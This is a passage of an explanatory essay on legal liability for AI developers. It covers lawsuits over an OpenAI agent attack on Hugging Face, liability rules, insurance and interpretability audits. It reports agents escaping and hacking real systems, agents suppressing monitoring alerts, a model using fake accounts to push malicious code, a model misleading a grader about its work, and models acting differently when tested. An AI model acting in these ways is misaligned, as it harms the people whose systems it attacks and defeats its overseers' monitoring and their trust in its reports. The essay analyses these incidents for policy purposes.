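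Anthropic made its search before the White House issued the order, which shows that a developer can have other reasons to look. It may have wanted to protect its reputation after the Hugging Face attack, or to fix its tests before something worse happened. It has turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these".

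Investigators can prevent companies from destroying unread documents. Sabin reports that several state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve internal documents. Such a request keeps the documents available as evidence but does not oblige the company to search them.

### Lawsuits and investigations

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state's claims about control are that OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards during experiments and did not follow its own policies. Its claims about knowledge are that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped and misled the public about how closely it supervised them.

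California does not need to prove that OpenAI knew about the attack while it was happening. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only from Hugging Face, and the state treats this as evidence of poor monitoring. But the state also alleges repeatedly in its complaint that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous, possibly because one of its two claims is that OpenAI is a public nuisance. In an earlier nuisance case about lead paint, a California appeals court required proof that manufacturers had known of the hazard when they promoted the paint.

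Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the state wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit singles out the company for a problem every major laboratory has identified, and that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has ruled on the allegations.

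The state also cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Such interference would make the should-have-known rule harder to apply, because a developer could monitor its agents with reasonable care and still see nothing. It could then escape responsibility under that rule, though not under the control rule.

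Kovacs (2026) reported in September, in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*, that OpenAI also faced a lawsuit over its agents' attacks and that Anthropic had warned that liability for autonomous AI remained an open legal question. The question is open partly because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, generally applies to people who intentionally access a computer without permission, and a developer can argue that it never intended its agents to do so.

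A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would address that problem by making the companies behind AI agents liable when the agents hack into other people's systems. Lopez (2026) points out in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work* that California knew whom to sue because the agents belonged to OpenAI. An agent that copied itself to a rented server and paid for it with its own funds might have no identifiable owner. Lopez, who runs an AI accountability organisation, accepts that nobody has documented such a case. A control rule would still need a way to trace the agent to whoever launched it.

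Nguyen and colleagues list other authorities that are still investigating: a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission (which enforces consumer protection and competition law), and the attorneys general of several states, including Alabama and Montana. A coalition of 15 states contends in the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* that the model operated without adequate safeguards or oversight. This allegation is mainly about control, while the coalition's demand for transparency reflects how little the states can find out for themselves.

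European law may cover only part of the incident. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, reports that it may not cover the model OpenAI blames. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models mostly concern models that a company supplies to others, and OpenAI had kept this one for its own use. A developer could therefore have complete control of its most dangerous model but fewer duties to examine it than to examine a weaker model that it sells.

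### Treating AI as an ultrahazardous activity

Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, proposes a form of strict liability that American courts already apply to activities such as blasting with dynamite. Blasting is useful, but care can't always stop debris from landing somewhere unexpected, so whoever does the blasting pays for the harm even if they were careful. Porcaro, who teaches at Duke Law School, argues that advanced AI puts computer systems at similar risk because no safeguard is perfect.

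The proposal might make a model's hosting provider and its user jointly liable for harm from testing or using the model, so a victim could claim the full amount from either. OpenAI was both in the Hugging Face case. If the proposal did apply this way, a court would not have to decide whether OpenAI's staff should have stopped the tests in June, and failing to notice the attack would not reduce the company's liability.

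Porcaro acknowledges that courts have traditionally applied this doctrine to activities that threaten physical injury or property damage, not data theft or financial loss. He thinks that courts might extend it, particularly to cyberattacks that cause physical harm, or that state legislatures could act instead.

The Hugging Face attack may also fit the doctrine poorly, because the doctrine is for activities that remain very dangerous even with reasonable care. OpenAI's technical report concludes that the guardrails it uses for its public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. If so, ordinary care might have stopped the attack, which helps a victim who sues for negligence but weakens the comparison with dynamite.

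Kahn reports three objections to strict liability for AI companies: it might not work, it could restrict open-source development, and it might push AI companies into their customers' businesses.

The open-source objection is strongest if developers are liable for whatever anyone does with their models, because a developer that has published its weights cannot monitor the people who run copies or charge them for the risk. Porcaro's version would affect open-source developers less, because he would place liability on hosts and users, which spares a developer that only publishes weights. But that developer would then have less reason to look for flaws before publication, when it can still correct them for everybody.

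The concern about customers' businesses arises because control is hard to share. If the developer in the triage case had to pay for mistakes in hospitals it could not supervise, it might stop supplying vendors and sell its own triage product. One company would then have more of the control and information, which could make accidents easier to prevent, but hospitals would have fewer suppliers to choose from.

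### The case for negligence

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan gives a qualified defence of negligence as the main basis for claims against developers of general-purpose models, arguing that it takes better account of benefits to people other than the developer. Suppose releasing a model would earn its developer €30 million and bring the public another €50 million in benefits, but would cause €60 million of harm even with reasonable care. Society would gain €20 million from the release. Under strict liability, the developer would lose €30 million by releasing the model, so it would not release it. Under negligence, it would release the model, but the victims would bear the harm.

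Dangerous tests can have such benefits too. OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems, which is useful information for people who defend those systems. If developers had to pay for every accident during testing, they might run fewer tests as well as make them safer. This is a reasonable concern about strict liability, but it does not excuse a test that a company could easily have run more safely.

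Ramakrishnan also lists the information a trial produces as a factor in choosing a liability rule. A negligence trial can reveal more than a strict liability trial, because the court has to establish what the developer did and knew. In the Hugging Face case, the court would examine who saw each alert and why they let the tests continue. Under strict liability, OpenAI could accept that its agents caused the damage and pay without explaining any of this.

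But the victim first needs enough evidence to bring a negligence case to trial. Ramakrishnan therefore proposes a "malfunction doctrine". If a model behaved much like a person committing a crime or an intentional wrong, the victim could take the case to a jury without further proof of carelessness. Hugging Face could use this doctrine, since breaking into a company's computers is a crime when a person does it. Ramakrishnan would also let victims recover for economic or emotional harm from such behaviour, which negligence law often does not cover.

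His proposal would bring negligence somewhat closer to the control rule. The developer could still defend itself by showing that it took reasonable care, and records of its inspections would help. A developer that had not monitored its agents would have little evidence to give the jury.

Ramakrishnan expects the threat of liability to discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, which especially worries him because society relies on developers to discover those risks. He does not claim that negligence liability solves this problem of strategic ignorance, and he concludes that changes to liability rules cannot fully correct it. He thinks government institutions or independent experts need the power to ensure that developers investigate and reduce the dangers before anyone is hurt.

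### Harm that exceeds a company's assets

Any liability rule deters a company less when the company could cause more harm than it can pay for. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion runs tests that carry a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but the developer can lose no more than $100 billion, so its expected liability is $10 million a year. A safeguard that removed the risk for $30 million a year would be well worth its cost to society, but the developer would expect to lose money by buying it.

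Negligence can work slightly better than strict liability. Suppose a different safeguard costs $8 million a year and halves the risk. Under strict liability, the safeguard would save the developer only $5 million, so the developer would not buy it. Under negligence, a court might hold the developer liable for the entire catastrophe if it lacked the safeguard, but excuse it if it had the safeguard. Buying the safeguard would then save the developer $10 million, which is more than it costs. This advantage disappears if the court excuses a developer without the safeguard for harm that the safeguard would not have prevented. Neither rule would persuade the developer to buy the $30 million safeguard.

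Smaller companies reach this limit sooner. Kahn noted in the October newsletter that Character.ai, a chatbot company that families had sued over harm to their children, had filed for bankruptcy. People with claims against a bankrupt company usually share what is left with its other creditors. A large company could also try to limit its losses by running risky tests through a subsidiary with few assets.

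Gabriel Weil, an American law professor whose *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* Ramakrishnan cites, proposes making developers pay for some of the risk of a catastrophe before one happens, while they still have the money. When an AI system causes a small harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, courts would add punitive damages for the larger risk, even if the developer had not acted maliciously.

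In the example, the developer escapes $90 million of expected liability each year. If the same tests caused a minor break-in about once every ten years, punitive damages of $900 million for each break-in would make up the difference. To set that amount, a court would need to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened, and experts could disagree about it by a factor of a thousand. The US Supreme Court has indicated that punitive damages of ten or more times the victim's compensation will rarely be constitutional. If the break-in did $1 million of damage, a $900 million award would be 900 times the compensation.

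Weil's proposal would make discovering a near miss much more expensive for the developer. Anthropic's false tip did almost no damage, so disclosing it cost the company relatively little. If discovering a similar incident could cost hundreds of millions of dollars, a developer would have a strong reason to prevent such incidents, but also a strong reason not to search its old logs for them. Punitive damages would therefore work best for incidents that victims notice themselves, as Hugging Face did.

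Compulsory insurance addresses insolvency more directly. Suppose the invented developer, whose model has a 20% chance of a flaw that would cause €100 million of harm, has only €20 million. Even under the control rule, it expects to pay €4 million if it does not inspect the model and €6.5 million if it does, so it does not inspect. If the law required insurance for the full €100 million and premiums matched the risk, its costs would rise to €20 million without inspection and €10.5 million with it. Inspection would then be cheaper, and victims would receive full compensation.

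An insurer could also refuse to cover a dangerous test until the developer improved its monitoring. The insurer would then have a financial reason to look inside the developer's systems before an accident. This would work only if the insurer had enough access and expertise to judge the risk and set its premiums accordingly.

Lawmakers would also have to decide how much insurance to require. No insurer could pay for $1 trillion of harm, and even much smaller policies could be hard to buy if insurers exclude AI risks. Volunteers who publish a small open-source model could not afford the premiums a leading laboratory would pay, so lawmakers would need to exempt them or base the required coverage on how dangerous each model is.

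American nuclear law offers a way to raise more money than one insurer can provide. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957, as amended, requires each operator of a large reactor to carry private insurance. If an accident costs more than that insurance covers, all the operators contribute to a shared fund, which brings the total to more than $10 billion. A similar fund for leading AI developers would give each a financial reason to care whether its rivals inspect their models. But it would cover only a small part of a $1 trillion catastrophe, and the Act also limits the nuclear industry's total liability, so the public could bear the remaining losses.

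## Can the law reward looking inside without rewarding false transparency?

A court or insurer that wants to reward a developer for inspecting its models has to distinguish a real inspection from a report that only reassures. How well it can do this depends on what current interpretability methods find and how often their results are wrong.

### Faults that researchers have traced

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method, developed at Anthropic, for turning a model's activations into ordinary sentences. The method trains two copies of a language model. One describes the activations in words, and the other tries to rebuild them from the description alone. Training rewards accurate rebuilding because a description that makes this possible must contain much of the original information.

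The method helped to explain why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. The descriptions mentioned the other language long before the model used it, and suggested that the model had treated the user as a non-native speaker. They led the researchers to suspect faulty training data. The researchers then found the data Anthropic had to correct, which contained questions translated into English with answers still in the original language.

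In another case, Claude Mythos Preview ignored an instruction not to use macros in a programming task and added a line to its code saying it had used none. It gave no reason for this in its written output, but the descriptions of its activations referred to misleading the task's grader.

The method also suggests that models often register that they are being tested. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs of this in 16% of cases in a test of destructive coding, although the model never mentioned it. The figure was 26% on a popular coding benchmark and less than 1% in real conversations. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, good test results are weaker evidence than they seem.

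Reading a model's written reasoning may not solve this problem. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning.

### How often inspections fail

The descriptions can be false. Some mention phrases that do not appear in the text the model was reading. Researchers can check for those errors, but claims about the model's reasoning are harder to check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for recurring themes and confirm them with other methods.

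They also tested the method on a model that Anthropic had trained to have a hidden motive. An AI investigator using the descriptions, but without access to the training data, identified the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% with other tools. This is a large improvement, but the investigator still failed in at least 85% of attempts.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a broader comparison in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours each, such as inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's interests, and not to admit to it. An AI investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses at its hidden behaviour, succeeding if any was right.

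With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without looking inside the model. It used another AI model to write many varied openings, which the target model continued as plain text. Tools that examined or altered activations did worse than the best tool, and one reduced the success rate to 22.3%. That tool pushed the activations towards honesty, and the models often produced false confessions of faults, which misled the investigator.

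These results may understate what a skilled team could do, because the investigator was a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5. They may also overstate it, because a planted fault can be easier to find than one that emerges during normal training.

A model's own explanations are a separate problem. In one of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' examples, Claude Opus 4.6 had to do a sum using a calculation tool that researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the discrepancy, so a user would have believed that the number came from the tool. Its activations suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool. *A risk-based approach to assessing liability risk for AI-driven harms* (2024) concludes that models' own explanations are too unreliable to determine liability.

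### Can anyone certify that a model is safe?

*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) argues that alignment concerns what a model optimises for, so nobody can fully establish that a model is aligned without interpretability. The position paper *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) makes a related case against relying on behavioural tests. AuditBench's results do not refute either argument, because they show that outside testing currently finds more planted faults, not that it can prove a model has none.

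Leading interpretability teams have become less ambitious. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had shifted from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to solving particular problems. Lindsey describes a similar change at Anthropic, made partly because the company needs to investigate its models' misbehaviour now.

Other researchers are more hopeful. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that people can now understand most individual neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. He calls this a working hypothesis, and The Information describes the work as controversial. Even if he is right, a regulator would need to know how billions of understandable parts behave together in untested situations.

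A recent dispute shows what a court might face. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. In nine of 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 took actions outside the test's scope that affected real people and organisations. In one case, it used fake accounts to press a developer to approve malicious code.

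According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagree about why newer models behaved better. Their training may have improved, or they may have recognised the test. If a developer asked a court for credit for fixing such a problem, the judge would have to settle a question on which specialists disagree.

### Five ways to reward inspection

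*The Foreseeability Paradox* argues that whether anyone can foresee harm from AI depends largely on its creators' diligence, which the law currently discourages. Lawmakers could try to correct this in several ways, but a company could exploit each one.

| | What a court must verify | How a company could qualify without learning anything | What injured people could lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lower liability for a higher explainability score** | That the score reflects how the model really works | Train the model to score well, or help to write an easy benchmark | Part of their compensation |
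| **Fixed duty to inspect** | That the company did the required inspection competently | Run the required tools on harmless questions | All compensation for missed faults, if compliance is a full defence |
| **Legal protection for self-audits** | That the audit was genuine and the company corrected what it found | Label ordinary engineering records as audits | Evidence for their claims |
| **Lower penalties for prompt disclosure** | When and how the company found the problem | Report minor incidents and leave old logs unread | Nothing, if only fines are lower |
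| **Access for outside auditors** | The auditor's independence, skill and access | Choose a lenient auditor and a narrow task | Little, unless a clean report is a defence |

### Paying less for a better score

*Legal Liability for Unavoidable AI Harm Should Depend on Explainability* (2025) supports the first design with a game-theoretic model, which analyses how parties respond to each other's incentives. It assumes that some AI failures, such as hallucinations, are unavoidable. Developers would face less liability as they demonstrated greater explainability on a benchmark. Courts would use the benchmark to judge whether the harm was unavoidable or came from a deficient design.

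In the earlier invented example, the developer's model causes expected harm of €20 million if it is not inspected. Inspection, repairs and safer training have the same costs and effects as before. Suppose a court cannot tell avoidable harm from unavoidable harm, so it reduces damages for every developer with a top score. The developer can earn that score with a real inspection or with polished explanations that cost €2 million and reveal nothing.

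| What the developer does | Expected harm | Its cost with no discount | Its cost with a 60% discount | Its cost with a 90% discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Buys the explanations only | 20 | 22 | 10 | 4 |
| Inspects and repairs | 5 | 10.5 | 7.5 | 6 |
| Inspects, repairs and uses safer training | 2.5 | 9.25 | 7.75 | 7 |

With no discount on liability, the developer's cheapest choice is also the safest. With a 60% discount, the developer drops the safer training, and the expected harm doubles. With a 90% discount, the developer buys only the explanations, and the victims bear 18 of the 20 in expected harm.

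The table assumes that victims can always prove their claims. Where they cannot, an opaque developer needs a reason to create records, but a discount may not be enough. In the earlier example where victims won only one in five claims against an opaque developer, the developer expected to pay 4 in damages, while inspection and repairs would cost 5.5. Even complete immunity would not persuade it to inspect, though a presumption against opaque developers could.

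The proposal relies on "industry-driven benchmarking standards". Companies in the industry have the expertise to write these standards, but they would also be reducing their own liability. They could choose tests that their existing methods pass, or that only the largest laboratories can afford.

Developers could also train a model to look transparent. When Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models not to confess to hidden behaviours, the models confessed much less often, but the behaviours remained. A benchmark that rewarded reassuring answers could have the same effect even if no one intended to deceive.

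A better benchmark would test how well a developer's staff can find faults in its model. An independent body could plant faults in copies of the model, then count how many the staff found and how many false alarms they raised. The court could then rely on a measured detection rate instead of judging an explanation. But the result would depend heavily on who planted the faults and how. The AuditBench investigator's average success rate across tools was 51.3% with the easiest group of models and 22.2% with the hardest.

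### A fixed duty to inspect

A duty to inspect doesn't reward developers for a score, since every developer has to inspect. But it is hard to decide what an inspection must include. Requiring one particular method could make inspections worse, as pushing activations towards honesty did in AuditBench.

The best method also varies by fault. The sparse autoencoder, an interpretability tool that breaks activations down into patterns people can recognise, gave little benefit overall in AuditBench. But for one group of models with a hidden bias against AI regulation, it raised the investigator's success from one run in 16 to eight. None of the tools for looking inside the models helped to find a different fault, a habit of giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. A method that generated imaginary users exposed that habit in nearly every run on two groups of models.

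Courts applying negligence law might define the duty narrowly. According to an article from LawAI, a research institute on AI and law, they will probably ask whether a company used well-established alignment techniques rather than whether it should have built such a system at all. A company could then buy a standard audit each year and do nothing more. It would have little reason to invent a better method, as with any should-have-known rule.

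The AuditBench scoring points to another difficulty. An investigation that produces ten guesses, one of them correct, is useful to an engineer, but in a later trial the same list could look like ten warnings that the company ignored. A workable duty would require the company to record how it followed up each suspicion, and would protect the company from blame for discarding a suspicion after a reasonable check.

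### Protecting self-audits

Companies might inspect more if the results could not be used against them in court. A claimant could, for example, quote Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5 against the company. Anthropic reported that the model sometimes took reckless actions, and that interpretability analyses indicated it was "aware that these actions are transgressive" while it took them.

A safe harbour would limit the liability of a company that carries out an approved audit. RAND's *Tort Liability and Governance for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists safe harbours among six tools that a panel of experts proposed. A privilege is narrower, because the company remains liable but does not have to hand over the audit.

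American lending law has had a privilege for self-testing since 1996. A lender that tests itself for discrimination, for instance by sending actors to pose as borrowers, can keep the results out of court if it corrects the violations it finds. The privilege covers only information the test created, so claimants can still obtain loan files. The lender loses the privilege if it uses the results in its own defence.

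These conditions would suit AI audits fairly well. They stop a company from hiding its ordinary records or disclosing only its good results. But an injured patient would lose more than a rejected borrower does, because the borrower can still find the pattern in the loan files. The patient may need the developer's own research to understand a closed model. If a privilege covered that research, she would need the right to have her own expert examine the model.

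The requirement to correct faults is also harder to apply to AI models. A lender can approve a loan it wrongly refused, but retraining a model may only teach it to hide the fault. The court would need evidence that the behaviour had stopped, which raises the dispute over Mythos 5 again.

### Credit for prompt disclosure

Reducing penalties for companies that report their own problems, as Arlen and Kraakman recommended for corporate crime, takes less from victims. They can still claim full compensation if only the fines are lower. It would also be easier for courts, which would mostly check dates and records.

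The EPA has followed a policy of this kind since 1995. It drops the punitive part of a fine for a company that finds a violation through systematic checks, reports it within 21 days and corrects it. If the company meets the other conditions but didn't find the violation through systematic checks, the EPA cuts that part by 75%. A company gets no reduction if a regulator or a victim would have found the violation first, or if the violation caused serious harm.

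Under similar rules, Anthropic might have earned credit for finding the false tip to the Philadelphia police in its own logs and disclosing it 11 days later. OpenAI would have earned none for the attack on Hugging Face, since it learned of the attack from the victim.

A short deadline can produce an incomplete report. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company had used an AI search to scan about 141,000 transcripts, partly because it wanted to disclose quickly. The scan missed a set of transcripts that included a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

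Anthropic's explanation also changed. The company first stressed that a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet and that the models had treated real systems as part of the exercise. By 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it also blamed alignment problems, including motivated reasoning.

A good disclosure rule would give companies provisional credit for a quick report and the rest of the credit after a thorough search. Companies should also keep their credit when they correct an earlier account, or they will have a reason to defend its mistakes.

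### Letting outsiders in

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) finds that many AI laboratories disclose too little about their safety measures and testing procedures. An outside auditor could examine these without making them public.

Anthropic was preparing material for one such auditor, the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, when it found the transcripts it had missed. The prospect of an outside review therefore improved the company's own search before the review had finished. According to Anthropic, METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and interview employees, who are allowed to share confidential information.

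However, the arrangement is voluntary, lasts eight weeks, and can be extended only if both sides agree. A company with more to hide could choose a shorter period, a friendlier auditor or a narrower question. To prevent this, a regulator could assign the auditor and let the auditor decide when it had seen enough.

Auditors would not always need a copy of the weights, which developers guard most closely. The most successful tools in AuditBench worked from outside the model, but they needed more than an ordinary chat window. The investigator had to be able to write the start of the model's answer, have the model continue plain text, or have it produce the user's side of a conversation. A developer could provide these functions on its own servers at little risk. Tracing a fault to its cause, as with the Russian answers, would still require access to activations and training data.

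### Would credit for explanations make AI less safe?

Money spent on explaining a model can't be spent on making it safer. *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) predicts that companies facing uncertain legal risks will put substantial resources into explainable models even if these are no more accurate or safe. The prediction relied partly on the AI Liability Directive, which has since been withdrawn, but any explainability discount would revive the incentive. In the invented example, a 60% discount was enough to make the developer give up safer training, even though it could afford both.

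A more explainable model may be less accurate. In *Explainable AI under contract and tort law* (2020), Hacker, Krestel and colleagues argue that negligence law already requires doctors to weigh accuracy against explainability. If two models perform equally well, the doctor must choose the explainable one. If the unexplained model is more accurate, the doctor may use it only when the gain in accuracy outweighs the risk of errors that an explanation would help catch.

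Suppose an opaque triage assistant misranks 5% of patients and nurses catch 10% of those mistakes, so that 4.5% of patients keep a wrong ranking. An explainable assistant that misranks 8% is safer only if its explanations help nurses catch more than about 44% of its mistakes. Experiments with radiologists and other clinicians give little reason to assume that explanations would help that much.

The trade-off is sometimes smaller. Hacker and colleagues tested how well seven types of model recognised spam among 1,839 text messages. A neural network classified 98.5% correctly, a simpler linear model 98.3% (about four more mistakes), and a model that weighs each word separately 97.7%. But spam is an easy problem, and they accept that the trade-off may remain for harder ones such as recognising images.

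Newer work shows that better learning and better interpretability can go together. Cammarata examined an older image-recognition network in which almost none of the last layer's neurons were understandable. Design changes that other researchers had made to help such networks learn raised the share of understandable neurons to at least 99%, without a larger model or different data.

Natural language autoencoders don't require a choice between models, because researchers apply them to a model after training and leave its accuracy unchanged. But they write hundreds of words or word fragments for every activation they read, which takes so much computing power that Anthropic considers them impractical for large-scale monitoring during training. A developer therefore has to choose which outputs to examine, and a rule that rewards the number of explanations would encourage it to choose those that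 take the least computing power to explain.

In the triage case, the most useful spending would have been on a set of short test notes and a change to the assistant's standing instructions, neither of which would have raised an explainability score.
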